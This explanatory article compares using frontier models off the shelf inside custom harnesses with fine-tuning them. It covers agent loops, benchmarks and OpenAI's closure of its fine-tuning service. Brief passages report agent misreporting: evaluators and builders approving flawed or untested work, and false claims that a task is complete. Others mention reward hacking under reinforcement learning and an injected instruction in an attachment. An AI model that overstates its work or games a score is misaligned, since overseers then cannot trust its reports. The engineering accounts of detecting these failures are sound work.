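# Off-the-shelf frontier models with custom tools, compared with fine-tuning

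## What does it mean to use a model off the shelf?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, calling software tools and using their results along the way. Companies use agents to fix bugs, answer customers and operate other programs. A company that wants an agent for a particular job can fine-tune a released model, which means training it further to suit the job better. Or it can use the model off the shelf, as its developer released it, and work on the instructions, tools and control software around it.

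Most customers of closed frontier models now use them off the shelf, and OpenAI is shutting down the service that lets customers fine-tune its models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model is closed if customers can send text to it but cannot download it.

### What training changes

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into short units called tokens, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces a reply. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine the function's behaviour, and they stay fixed afterwards. A model that has handled a million refund requests has the same weights as before the first, so anything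 specific to a shop or customer must be included in the input text.

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, they run the model over a very large amount of text and repeatedly adjust its weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. For Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which were released in June 2026 and share one set of weights, Anthropic lists the data as text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. A pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions, so the developer then uses post-training to turn it into a usable assistant.

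Post-training relies mainly on two methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and customers who fine-tune a model use the same two. Supervised fine-tuning needs a supply of examples of good behaviour, which the model learns to imitate as training makes each token in them more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. This requires tasks and a reliable score, and it can produce methods that nobody demonstrated, including ways to earn the score without doing the task.

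This is called agentic training when the attempts are multi-step tasks with tools. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), describes planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors as behaviours that developers increasingly train into the weights by having models practise in interactive environments. An off-the-shelf frontier model has therefore already had a lot of agentic training. Its developer chose the practice tasks with a broad range of customers in mind, so each customer still has to decide whether to add more training for a narrower purpose.

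A company can be both a customer for one model and the developer of another. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) presents a coding model that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made by applying reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Because Cognition trained Kimi K3 further, it did not use that model off the shelf, but a programmer who uses SWE-2.1 unchanged is using it off the shelf.

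### The agent loop

On its own, a model only turns text into more text. The harness is all the software around the model that makes it an agent. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven coding harnesses and defined the harness as everything except the model. Many writers call it a "scaffold". An evaluation harness, by contrast, wraps a finished agent to run it through a set of test tasks.

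At the centre of the harness is a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in outline it goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the input: general instructions, a description of each tool and the fields that a call to it must contain, and the user's request.
2. The model produces either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command in this folder".
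3. If the output is a tool call, the harness carries it out and appends both the call and its result to the input.
4. The harness sends the lengthened input to the model, which again produces a message or a tool call.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, or when it reaches a limit that the builder of the harness has set.

The software needed to use a model off the shelf can be very small. Barbaste and colleagues describe mini-SWE-agent, a research harness with about 100 lines of code and a single tool, a command line. It caps cost and the number of steps to stop runaway attempts.

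Because the weights do not change during use, the model carries nothing over from one pass to the next except what is in the input. Codex therefore resends the whole conversation each time, and the input keeps growing. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. This process, called compaction, always risks losing a detail that matters later.

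### One refund from start to finish

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop runs an off-the-shelf model in a small harness with three tools: verify_identity, process_refund and send_confirmation. The tool names come from a sample test for a support agent in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*; the rest of the example is invented.

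Before the model runs, the harness assembles its input. The instructions give the shop's policy: check who the customer is before moving any money, refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, and pass anything above $100 to a staff member. The three tool descriptions come next, and then the customer's message, which includes an order number and an email address.

The model first outputs a call to verify_identity containing those two details. The call is only text in an agreed format, so nothing has happened in the shop's systems yet. The harness checks the format, looks up the order in the customer database and adds the results to the conversation: the details match, the kettle cost $64, and it arrived six days ago.

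With that in its input, the model produces a call to process_refund for $64. The harness checks the amount against the $100 ceiling. (The ceiling is in the instructions too, but a check in code still holds when the model fails to follow them.) The payment system then rejects the refund, because the customer paid $5 of the price with a voucher and only $59 can go back to the card. The harness adds this error to the conversation like any other result. On the next pass, the model calls process_refund for $59, and the refund goes through.

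The model then calls send_confirmation, and the harness sends the email. Next, the model writes the customer a short message explaining why the sum is $59. This output contains no tool call, so the loop ends after five passes through the model and four tool calls. If the model had kept requesting $64, a limit of perhaps ten passes would have ended the attempt, and the harness could have handed the case to staff.

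This took two abilities, and an agent can fail if it lacks either one. Task competence here means recognising that a cracked kettle qualifies for a refund and that the voucher reduces the amount. Interface competence means producing a call with the right tool name and fields, in the format this harness accepts.

The shop could have fine-tuned a model on thousands of old refund conversations, and might then have needed shorter instructions. It would still have needed the harness, because changing a model's weights doesn't connect it to the payment system, where the money is moved.

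### Ways to adapt a model

The table lists the main ways to fit a general model to a job, roughly from shallowest to deepest. Most agents combine several.

| Method | What changes | What it needs | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text at the start of the input | Someone who can state the job clearly | Carry over, often with rewording |
| Examples in the prompt | The input also holds a few worked cases | Good cases, and room in the context window | Carry over; the new model may need fewer |
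| Retrieved documents | The harness finds relevant text and adds it to the input | A searchable collection that someone keeps up to date | Carry over |
| Tools | The actions open to the agent | Code, access rights and clear descriptions | The code carries over; descriptions may need rewording |
| Written procedures | The harness loads step-by-step guidance when a task calls for it | Someone who knows how the job is done | Carry over, and can move between harnesses that share a file format |
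| Trained adapter | A small set of extra weights; the original weights stay as they were | Examples or scored tasks, computing power, and access to the weights or to the developer's training service | Lost; the customer must train a new one |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially all of the weights | The same, with more computing power, and the means to store and run a complete copy | Lost; the customer must train again |

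The first five methods leave the model's weights unchanged but serve different purposes. Guo and colleagues point out that better wording can clarify a task and bring out what a model can already do, but cannot supply missing knowledge or track a changing situation. Retrieved documents fill gaps in knowledge, such as this month's returns policy. Tools let the agent look things up and take actions. A written procedure may combine all of these. For example, a file on damaged goods might contain the order of checks, the exceptions and a script for calculating the refundable amount. The harness can show the model a one-line description of each file and load the full text only when it is relevant, which saves room in the context window. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined support the SKILL.md file format for these procedures.

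Adding an adapter is the first step that involves training. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation, the original weights stay frozen and training produces a small correction to add to them. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter represents its correction as the product of two thin blocks, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. An adapter therefore takes less compute to train and less space to store than a full set of weights, but it works only with the model it was trained on.

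What carries over to a new model may still need adjusting. Bolin notes that Codex ships with separate instruction files for particular models, even though users can run the harness with others. Anthropic writes that teams with good tests can retune their prompts and move to a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. Customers who fine-tuned their old model lose the trained weights, but they can reuse the example conversations, practice tasks and scoring programs on the next one.

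By the time Cognition released SWE-2.1, which it had trained from Kimi K3, a newer version of that model, Kimi K3.1, was available. SWE-2.1 scores 41.3 on FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's own coding benchmark, compared with 19.9 for Kimi K3.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, which consists of technical tasks on the command line, Kimi K3.1 leads by 59.7 to 50.0. A company that had only written instructions and tools for Kimi K3 could have tried Kimi K3.1 the day it was released. Cognition would have to repeat its training on Kimi K3.1 to find out whether the gains from that training add to those of the newer model.

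### How agents are scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way to grade each one, and the pass rate is the share of tasks an agent solves. An agent's grade should normally depend on the state of the world when the attempt ends. Anthropic's guide distinguishes this outcome from the trajectory, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and results. In the kettle case, a grader would check the payment records for a $59 refund, regardless of the closing message to the customer.

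Because a model samples its tokens at random from its probabilities, rerunning the same evaluation can give a different pass rate. Evaluators therefore average several attempts at each task, and they may also report how consistent an agent is. If an agent has a 75% chance of success on a task, it has a 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, but only a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding all three times. A programmer who can throw away a bad patch may care about the first figure, while the second is more relevant to a shop that wants the same good result every time and whose customers each get one attempt.

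Differences between pass rates come in percentage points. A rise from 40% to 50% is a gain of 10 points, although the agent solves a quarter more tasks than before. Small gaps often mean little. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, ran seven frontier models five times each on 100 software tasks, all in one harness. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra second with 63.7%, and even with that many runs the gap of 3.6 points was not statistically significant. (These scores include partial credit, so they are not strictly pass rates.)

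The best-known coding benchmark is SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a human-checked, more reliable subset of an older benchmark, SWE-bench. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent gets a real bug report or change request and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The agent never sees the tests that decide the result. It solves the problem only if all of them pass, both those that failed on the original code and those that already passed.

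Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes how these scores became a regular part of product launches and purchasing decisions, and how OpenAI then disowned the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. The second reason is contamination. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their published solutions, evidently from its training data.

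The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If an agent working from the description alone could solve none of them, its pass rate could not exceed about 84%, yet Anthropic reports 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. Some of the difference may come from good guesses about the hidden tests, but memory of the published fixes probably accounts for part of it. OpenAI at first recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the advice; its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

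SWE-bench Verified is still useful for comparisons in which only one thing varies. The full leaderboard mixes many models and harnesses, so the maintainers of SWE-bench also compare models by running each one in mini-SWE-agent, which gives it only a command line. A researcher can also hold the model fixed and vary the harness. Faulty tests then reject good solutions from both harnesses, and memorised fixes help in both, so neither flaw gives one harness an obvious advantage. But both flaws leave fewer problems on which the harness could make a difference, so the comparison may understate its effect.

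## Why have developers moved away from fine-tuning?

Developers moved away from fine-tuning mainly because newer general models kept overtaking specialised ones. In early 2023, a company that wanted a model for finance or medicine had good reason to train one. Over the next two years, researchers in medicine and competitive programming found that general models could beat specialised ones, at first with elaborate prompts and later without them. In May 2026, OpenAI began to close its self-serve fine-tuning service and told customers it was doing so because its general models had improved.

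### When specialised models looked necessary

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained its own 50-billion-weight language model from scratch, which is a deeper change than fine-tuning. The company assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text, including filings, news and press releases, and added 345 billion tokens of general text (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, *BloombergGPT*, 2023). Wu and colleagues argued, based on earlier models built for specific domains, that "general models cannot replace them". BloombergGPT beat existing models on financial tasks by a wide margin and stayed competitive on general ones.

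*FinGPT* (2023), a paper on open financial models, estimates that training BloombergGPT took 650,000 hours of graphics-processor time and cost $2.67 million. It adds that financial markets change fast enough to make such a model out of date and require another expensive round of training. General models were changing fast too. BloombergGPT appeared in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4, so Bloomberg had compared it with an older generation of models.

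*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) presents Med-PaLM 2, which Google built by fine-tuning a new general model, PaLM 2, on medical data and using elaborate prompting. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, up from 67.2% for its predecessor, Med-PaLM. Physicians who compared answers to 1,066 consumer health questions preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to other physicians' on eight of nine criteria. Google had improved the base model and the prompting as well as the medical training, so the 19-point rise on MedQA does not measure the effect of fine-tuning alone.

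### Prompting against medical training

A group based mainly at Microsoft then tried to beat Med-PaLM 2 without changing any of GPT-4's weights. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, called their method Medprompt. It works like this:

1. Before the test, GPT-4 answers each question in a training set and writes out its reasoning. The software discards the questions that GPT-4 got wrong and stores the others with the reasoning.
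2. For each test question, the software finds the five stored questions closest to it in meaning and puts them in the prompt as worked examples.
3. GPT-4 reasons through the test question and picks an answer. The software repeats this five times and shuffles the answer options each time, because GPT-4 tends to favour certain positions in a list.
4. The software takes the most frequent answer.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, with 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. It took five model calls per question, compared with up to 44 for Med-PaLM 2's method. Across nine medical benchmarks, GPT-4 with Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2 on eight and tied on one. With a simple five-example prompt, GPT-4 had scored only 81.4% on MedQA and trailed Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the nine benchmarks, so its lead came from better prompting. The written reasoning contributed most, adding about 3.4 points on MedQA.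 GPT-4 scored 86.9% with examples of its own reasoning, compared with 83.8% with examples that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2.

Anyone who tries many prompts on the same questions risks finding one that suits only those questions. Nori and colleagues therefore held back 20% of each benchmark's questions until they had settled on a method, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the rest.

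Their experiment compared a prompted GPT-4 with a fine-tuned PaLM 2, two models that differ in many other ways, and did not test a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for medicine. Medprompt also relied on training questions with known answers, which can be used for fine-tuning too. A hospital without such questions could not have used the method. Nori and colleagues thought that fine-tuning might add to the gains from prompting, and they warned that high scores on multiple-choice exams do not establish that a model is useful in medical practice.

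Ten months later, a newer model made most of Medprompt unnecessary. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to reason at length before answering, so it did without special prompting what Medprompt's most valuable step had made GPT-4 do. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt. Adding five worked examples to the prompt lowered its score, but taking a vote over several runs still helped. On a Japanese licensing exam held after the model's training data ended, o1-preview scored 98.2%, against 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. Memorised exam questions are therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

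### Contest training against a newer general model

OpenAI ran a similar comparison on its own models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a system built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI continued reinforcement learning on o1, its general reasoning model, with an emphasis on hard programming problems. Engineers then wrote a strategy for choosing which programs to submit, since the rules allowed only 50 submissions per problem.

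The strategy split each problem into its scored subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each. The model also wrote test inputs, and the software grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. It ranked the groups, partly with a learned scoring function, and submitted the best candidates in turn, starting with the hardest subtask. The engineers had tuned the ranking on problems from earlier olympiads.

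OpenAI measured each addition in simulated contests on CodeForces, a competition website that rates programmers much as chess federations rate players.

| System | What it adds | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | General reasoning model | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, model only | Further training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with a simple filter | Rejects programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
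| o1-ioi with the full strategy | Grouping, ranking and choice of submissions | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | Newer general model, no contest-specific strategy | 2724 | 99.8th |

Even in a system built for one kind of contest, specialised training raised o1's rating by only 134 points, while the hand-built strategy in the software around the model added another 407. The newer general model was rated 510 points higher than o1 with both.

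At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the middle of the field. Submitting 50 candidates at random would have scored about 156. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had often produced good programs that the selection strategy failed to pick out. A version of o3 then scored 396 on the same six problems with the normal limit of 50 submissions. OpenAI drew 1,024 attempts per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to check its work by writing a slow, simple program and comparing its outputs with those of a faster one. This checking replaced part of what the engineers had built by hand.

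This comparison also has limits. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, although it checked that the problems were not in the training data. The paper describes o3's additional training only as further reinforcement learning, which may well have included many programming problems. o3 was general in the sense that OpenAI had not built it for the olympiad. OpenAI also did not give o3 the contest training or the full strategy, so the results do not show whether either would have improved it.

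Later work suggests that specialised methods still help in these contests. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) sampled many solutions, grouped them by behaviour, ranked them and submitted them in turn, much as o1-ioi did. With this method, gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) goes further by combining supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated correction of solutions, specifically for programming contests.

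Fine-tuning can improve the model a developer has today, but the developer has to recover the cost before a better general model arrives. It can also damage the model in ways the developer doesn't notice. Couch (2026), in *You probably don't want to fine-tune*, warns that full fine-tuning makes a model more likely to lose general abilities. Even a model that only sorts insurance claims needs many abilities that its trainer might not think to test.

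### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

Two years before the closure, OpenAI predicted in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models. It reported that thousands of organisations had fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models since August 2023.

OpenAI's examples suggest that fine-tuning worked for some customers, though the company chose them to promote a service it was selling. The job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain job recommendations, which let it shorten its prompts by 80% and increase the messages it sent from under one million a month to about 20 million. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, worked with OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4 for customer service, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. Later that year, OpenAI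 announced that Cosine, a maker of coding agents, had achieved the best results then known on SWE-bench with a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

OpenAI announced the closure on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the stages:

- **7 May 2026:** Organisations that had never used the service could no longer create fine-tuning jobs.
- **2 July 2026:** OpenAI withdrew the same right from organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days.
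- **6 January 2027:** The remaining customers lose the ability to create new jobs.

Customers can keep using a model they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for 23 October 2026. A later version of the schedule lists 14 January 2027 as the retirement date for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with all their fine-tuned versions. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have about a week to use the model.

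### Why OpenAI closed it

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. According to the email, newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and required formats far more reliably than earlier ones. Prompting had also become the cheaper and quicker option, so OpenAI was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

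This explanation fits what OpenAI's staff had long recommended fine-tuning for. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, recommends it for specialised tasks and styles but advises against using it to teach a model facts. For facts, he prefers to put the text in the prompt, which is like letting a student take notes into an exam. If a newer model can follow a written description of the required style or format, a customer has less reason to fine-tune a model on examples.

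Demand may also have been low simply because OpenAI let customers fine-tune only old models. In a thread on its developer forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer points out that the service offered only GPT-4.1 variants for supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. Both date from April 2025, more than a year before the closure. Many customers would reasonably choose an unmodified GPT-5.5 over a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, so we can't tell from the low demand how many would have paid to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

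Other observers suspect a shortage of computing capacity. *The End of Finetuning* (2026), from the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space, groups the closure with the side projects that OpenAI cut in 2026 and says that it would make sense in an extreme shortage of processors. A forum user made a similar guess. OpenAI's service notice *Increased latency on fine-tuning jobs* (2025) provides slight direct evidence, since it attributes slow jobs to high load and says that engineers added capacity. But that incident lasted less than a day, and the high load also suggests that customers were still using the service in September 2025.

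Breunig (2026) is more critical of the large laboratories, arguing in *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* that they train their models for a handful of uses and for their own harnesses, which makes the models less general. If this is right, some customers lost the means to adapt a model just as they came to need it more.

Several customers told OpenAI that prompting did not meet their needs. In another thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one describes using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters because a prompt with retrieved documents did not give the characters consistent personalities. Another doubts that general models will ever be accurate enough for every profession. Neither gives test results, so it is hard to tell whether a newer model with a better prompt would have satisfied them. A third customer complains about the money spent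 on training a model that OpenAI would later switch off.

The closure is weak evidence that fine-tuning no longer works. A company can drop a product that helps some of its customers if the product earns too little or uses processors that the company could put to more profitable use. The customers with the most to gain from training could also leave for models with downloadable weights, which would look to OpenAI like falling demand. Latent Space reports that Cognition and Cursor, another seller of coding agents, have increased their training of such models. Sawers quotes a better-supported conclusion from Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI, that fine-tuning "isn't what the average AI engineer wants to do".

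### What customers can still fine-tune

Some providers of closed models still offered fine-tuning after OpenAI's announcement. Sawers reported in May 2026 that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Providers may offer fine-tuning for only some of their models. When Amazon opened fine-tuning for Claude in 2024, it offered Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of that generation. Amazon also introduced its own Nova models that year, with fine-tuning as an option.

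Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, extended access to fine-tuned GPT-4o there until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI's own service ends it. Only companies that had become fine-tuning customers for the model by the end of March 2026 qualify.

The French company Mistral still makes a case for fine-tuning in its documentation. It advises customers to start with prompting, which needs no training data and is easy to update, but says that fine-tuning works significantly better and that a fine-tuned model typically outperforms a larger one at lower cost. Mistral offers this as general guidance, without an experiment to show how far it holds for 2026 models.

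Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give customers the most freedom. Companies used to need their own cluster of processors to train one, but they can now use a rented service such as Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025. The customer supplies the data and writes the training procedure, and Tinker runs the computation and produces an adapter for an open-weight model. The customer can download the adapter and run it elsewhere, so they can keep using it even if one provider retires the model.

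## How does a harness fit a general model to a particular job?

A harness fits a general model to a job by controlling what the model can see, what it can do and which checks its work must pass. Developers mostly build one by watching an agent fail and adding what was missing. A small team at OpenAI worked this way when it had Codex write all the code for an internal product of about a million lines. *Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that progress was slow at first because the agent lacked tools and structure. Telling it to try harder almost never helped, so the engineers worked out which capability was missing and had Codex build it. They estimate that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, though they had no second project to compare it with.

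The online shop's refund agent can grow in the same way. With a loop, a page of instructions and three tools, it could handle a refund request for one cracked kettle. The harder cases that follow are hypothetical, but many resemble failures engineers have seen in real agents.

### Building up the refund agent

Even a capable model can fail when a tool gives it vague feedback. In the kettle case, the agent recovered from the rejected refund because the error message gave the reason and the refundable amount. If the message had been only "payment declined", the model might have kept requesting $64. Lopopolo's team also writes detailed error messages for the programs that check its code. Each message explains how to fix the error, so the model gets the instructions when it needs them.

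Successful tool calls can mislead a model too. NVIDIA adapted a LangChain harness to its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, which tended to stop after the first page of a long file. Engineers changed the harness to add a notice that more pages remained, and the three tests that had failed for this reason then passed. The number of tests passed rose only from 94 to 96 out of 127, so at least one test that had passed before must have failed afterwards.

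Next, a customer asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived 40 days ago, during a holiday period. The shop had extended its 30-day limit for that period, but the agent's instructions mention only the 30 days, so it refuses. The shop could paste every policy, promotion and warranty into the instructions, but Lopopolo's team tried a single large instruction file and abandoned it because it left less room for the task, went out of date, and contained so many rules that the agent could not tell which mattered. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that directs the agent to a folder of documents.

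For the shop, the equivalent is a search tool over its current policies. This only works if someone keeps the documents up to date, since an agent that finds last year's holiday policy may well apply it. OpenAI's team runs automatic checks for outdated documents and broken links, and a separate agent regularly looks for pages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

An agent can have the right facts and still follow the wrong steps. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components and lists procedures separately from other context because each can fail without the other. Suppose a customer returns one item from a discounted set of three. The agent finds the discount rules but refunds the item's full list price, so the customer keeps the other two for less than anyone else would pay. A written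 procedure for partial returns, which the harness loads only for such cases, would prevent this.

Loading guidance late also helps in long conversations, because compaction may have removed instructions the model received at the start. In a talk on the same project, Lopopolo recommends using review comments, failed checks and test results to repeat guidance when it becomes relevant. Gertler and colleagues point out that a mandatory rule still needs a control outside the model, such as the shop's $100 ceiling.

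A disputed refund can run to dozens of messages, with photographs, courier reports and details of earlier orders. Compaction lets the agent continue from a summary, but the summary may leave out the $5 voucher. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps the full log of events outside the context window. The harness can fetch any part of the log later, including details the summary left out.

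Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) reports that, on long tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would start to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Compaction did not fix this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. Anthropic's engineers instead cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with a written handover.

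A handover like this is essential when a job is too large for any context window. If the manufacturer recalled the kettle, for example, the shop would have to refund 3,000 customers. Each new session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent might pay some customers twice, or see many completed cases and conclude that the job is done. A progress file that lists every order and its status prevents this. The agent reads the file at the start of each session and updates it after every refund. It should still rely on the payment records to determine who has been paid, in case an earlier session crashed after sending money but before updating the file.

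Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) applies this approach to programming. One agent splits a specification into a list of tasks. A coding agent then works through them one feature at a time and leaves files that let the next session continue the work. Lopopolo's team stores its plans alongside the code, with logs of progress and decisions, so a later agent can also see why an earlier one chose a design.

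An agent may also stop too soon. The refund agent could tell a customer that the money has been sent when the payment system has only queued the request. Before ending the loop, the harness can look up the payment and, if it has not gone through, prompt the model to continue. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that a similar failure was the most common one in LangChain's coding agent. The agent wrote a solution, reread its code, decided that it looked fine and stopped without testing it.

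Code can check a payment, but not whether a letter to an upset customer is clear and polite. The shop could use a model for that, preferably in a separate agent from the one that wrote the letter. Anthropic's engineers found that agents confidently praise their own work even when a person would call it mediocre. A separate evaluator is also lenient, but it is easier to make strict. In early runs, Anthropic's evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineers had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its grades were reasonable.

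The evaluator is an example of a subagent, another agent with its own instructions, tools and context window that handles one part of a job. The shop could use another subagent to read a 200-page courier claim and return only the relevant facts, so the claim does not fill the main agent's context window. A subagent can also have fewer permissions than the main agent. If the subagent that opens customers' attachments has no refund tool, an instruction hidden in an attachment cannot make it pay anyone, though its report could still mislead the main agent. Each subagent adds cost and delay, and information can be lost when agents pass work to each other. For a $64 refund with a clear policy, one agent is probably enough.

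### A $9 game and a $200 game

An Anthropic engineer combined several of these components in a harness for building complete applications and compared it with a single agent. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, and both started from the same one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. It was to include editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the finished game. The fuller harness worked like this:

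1. A planner expanded the request into a specification with 16 features, spread over ten stages.
2. Before each stage, a builder and an evaluator agreed on what the finished work should do. For the stage that covered the level editor, they settled on 27 criteria.
3. The builder wrote the code and checked it.
4. The evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and graded the result. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the builder received a list of faults to repair.

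Gertler and colleagues report that the single agent took 20 minutes and $9, and its game did not work. Characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls. The fuller harness took 6 hours and $200 and produced a game that the engineer could play, although a character sank into a platform and a wall blocked the way through one level.

The harness cost about 22 times as much as the single agent, and the comparison doesn't show what the single agent could have done with the same money. For $200, the engineer could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best game, or told it to keep testing and repairing one game. The engineer also ran each approach only once on this request, so luck may explain some of the difference. The engineer who built the harness judged both results and knew which was which, although bias is unlikely to have much effect on a judgment as simple as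 whether a character moves.

It is also unclear which components made the difference. The planner changed the task by adding many features that were not in the request. When the engineer later cut the harness back drastically, the results got worse, and it was hard to tell which missing part caused this. Removing one component at a time was more informative. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer could drop the stages, but without the planner the builder still attempted a less ambitious program.

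### From 52.8% to 66.5% with the same model

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, measured its improvement on a benchmark. Trivedy reports that the company's coding agent rose from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with GPT-5.2-Codex as the model throughout. That is an increase from 47 tasks to about 59. LangChain made several changes to the harness:

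- New instructions told the agent to plan, build, test and repair, and to compare test results with the request instead of with its own code.
- When the agent tried to finish, the harness reminded it to check its work against the task.
- At the start, the harness gave the agent a list of nearby folders and installed tools.
- During the task, it warned the agent about the time limit.
- After many edits to the same file, it suggested a different approach. In some trajectories, the agent had made ten or more small variations on a solution that did not work.
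- The model reasoned at the highest setting while planning and checking, and one level lower in between.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole 13.7-point gain. *Evaluating Deep Agents CLI on Terminal Bench 2.0* (Trivedy and Yurtsev, 2025) reports two identical runs of an earlier version of the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 44.9% and 40.4%. The later gain is about three times the gap between those scores.

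More seriously, LangChain measured the improvement on the same 89 tasks it had used to find the agent's failures. Trivedy warns that changes can suit one task and harm others, but reports no test on tasks that the team had not studied. Some changes also suit the benchmark specifically. The instructions told the agent that automated tests would grade its work, and Trivedy acknowledges that real programming rarely has time limits as strict as the benchmark's.

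The amount of reasoning also made a large difference. With the highest setting throughout, the agent often ran out of time and scored 53.9%, compared with 63.6% at the next level down. Trivedy does not state which setting the 52.8% baseline used, so some of the gain may have come from a change in setting rather than from the new instructions and checks. LangChain also did not measure each change separately, so a developer who copied only the reminder to check the work could not predict how much it would help.

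### Letting a model improve the harness

LangChain had already automated part of the work by using agents to read the trajectories and suggest changes. Researchers have automated the whole cycle, which can then replace training. The software runs an agent on a set of tasks, and a model reads the trajectories and proposes an edit to the prompt or code. The software keeps the edit if scores rise on tasks the model did not see when it wrote the edit. Because the weights stay the same, this works with closed models. Like reinforcement learning, it needs practice tasks and a reliable way to score them.

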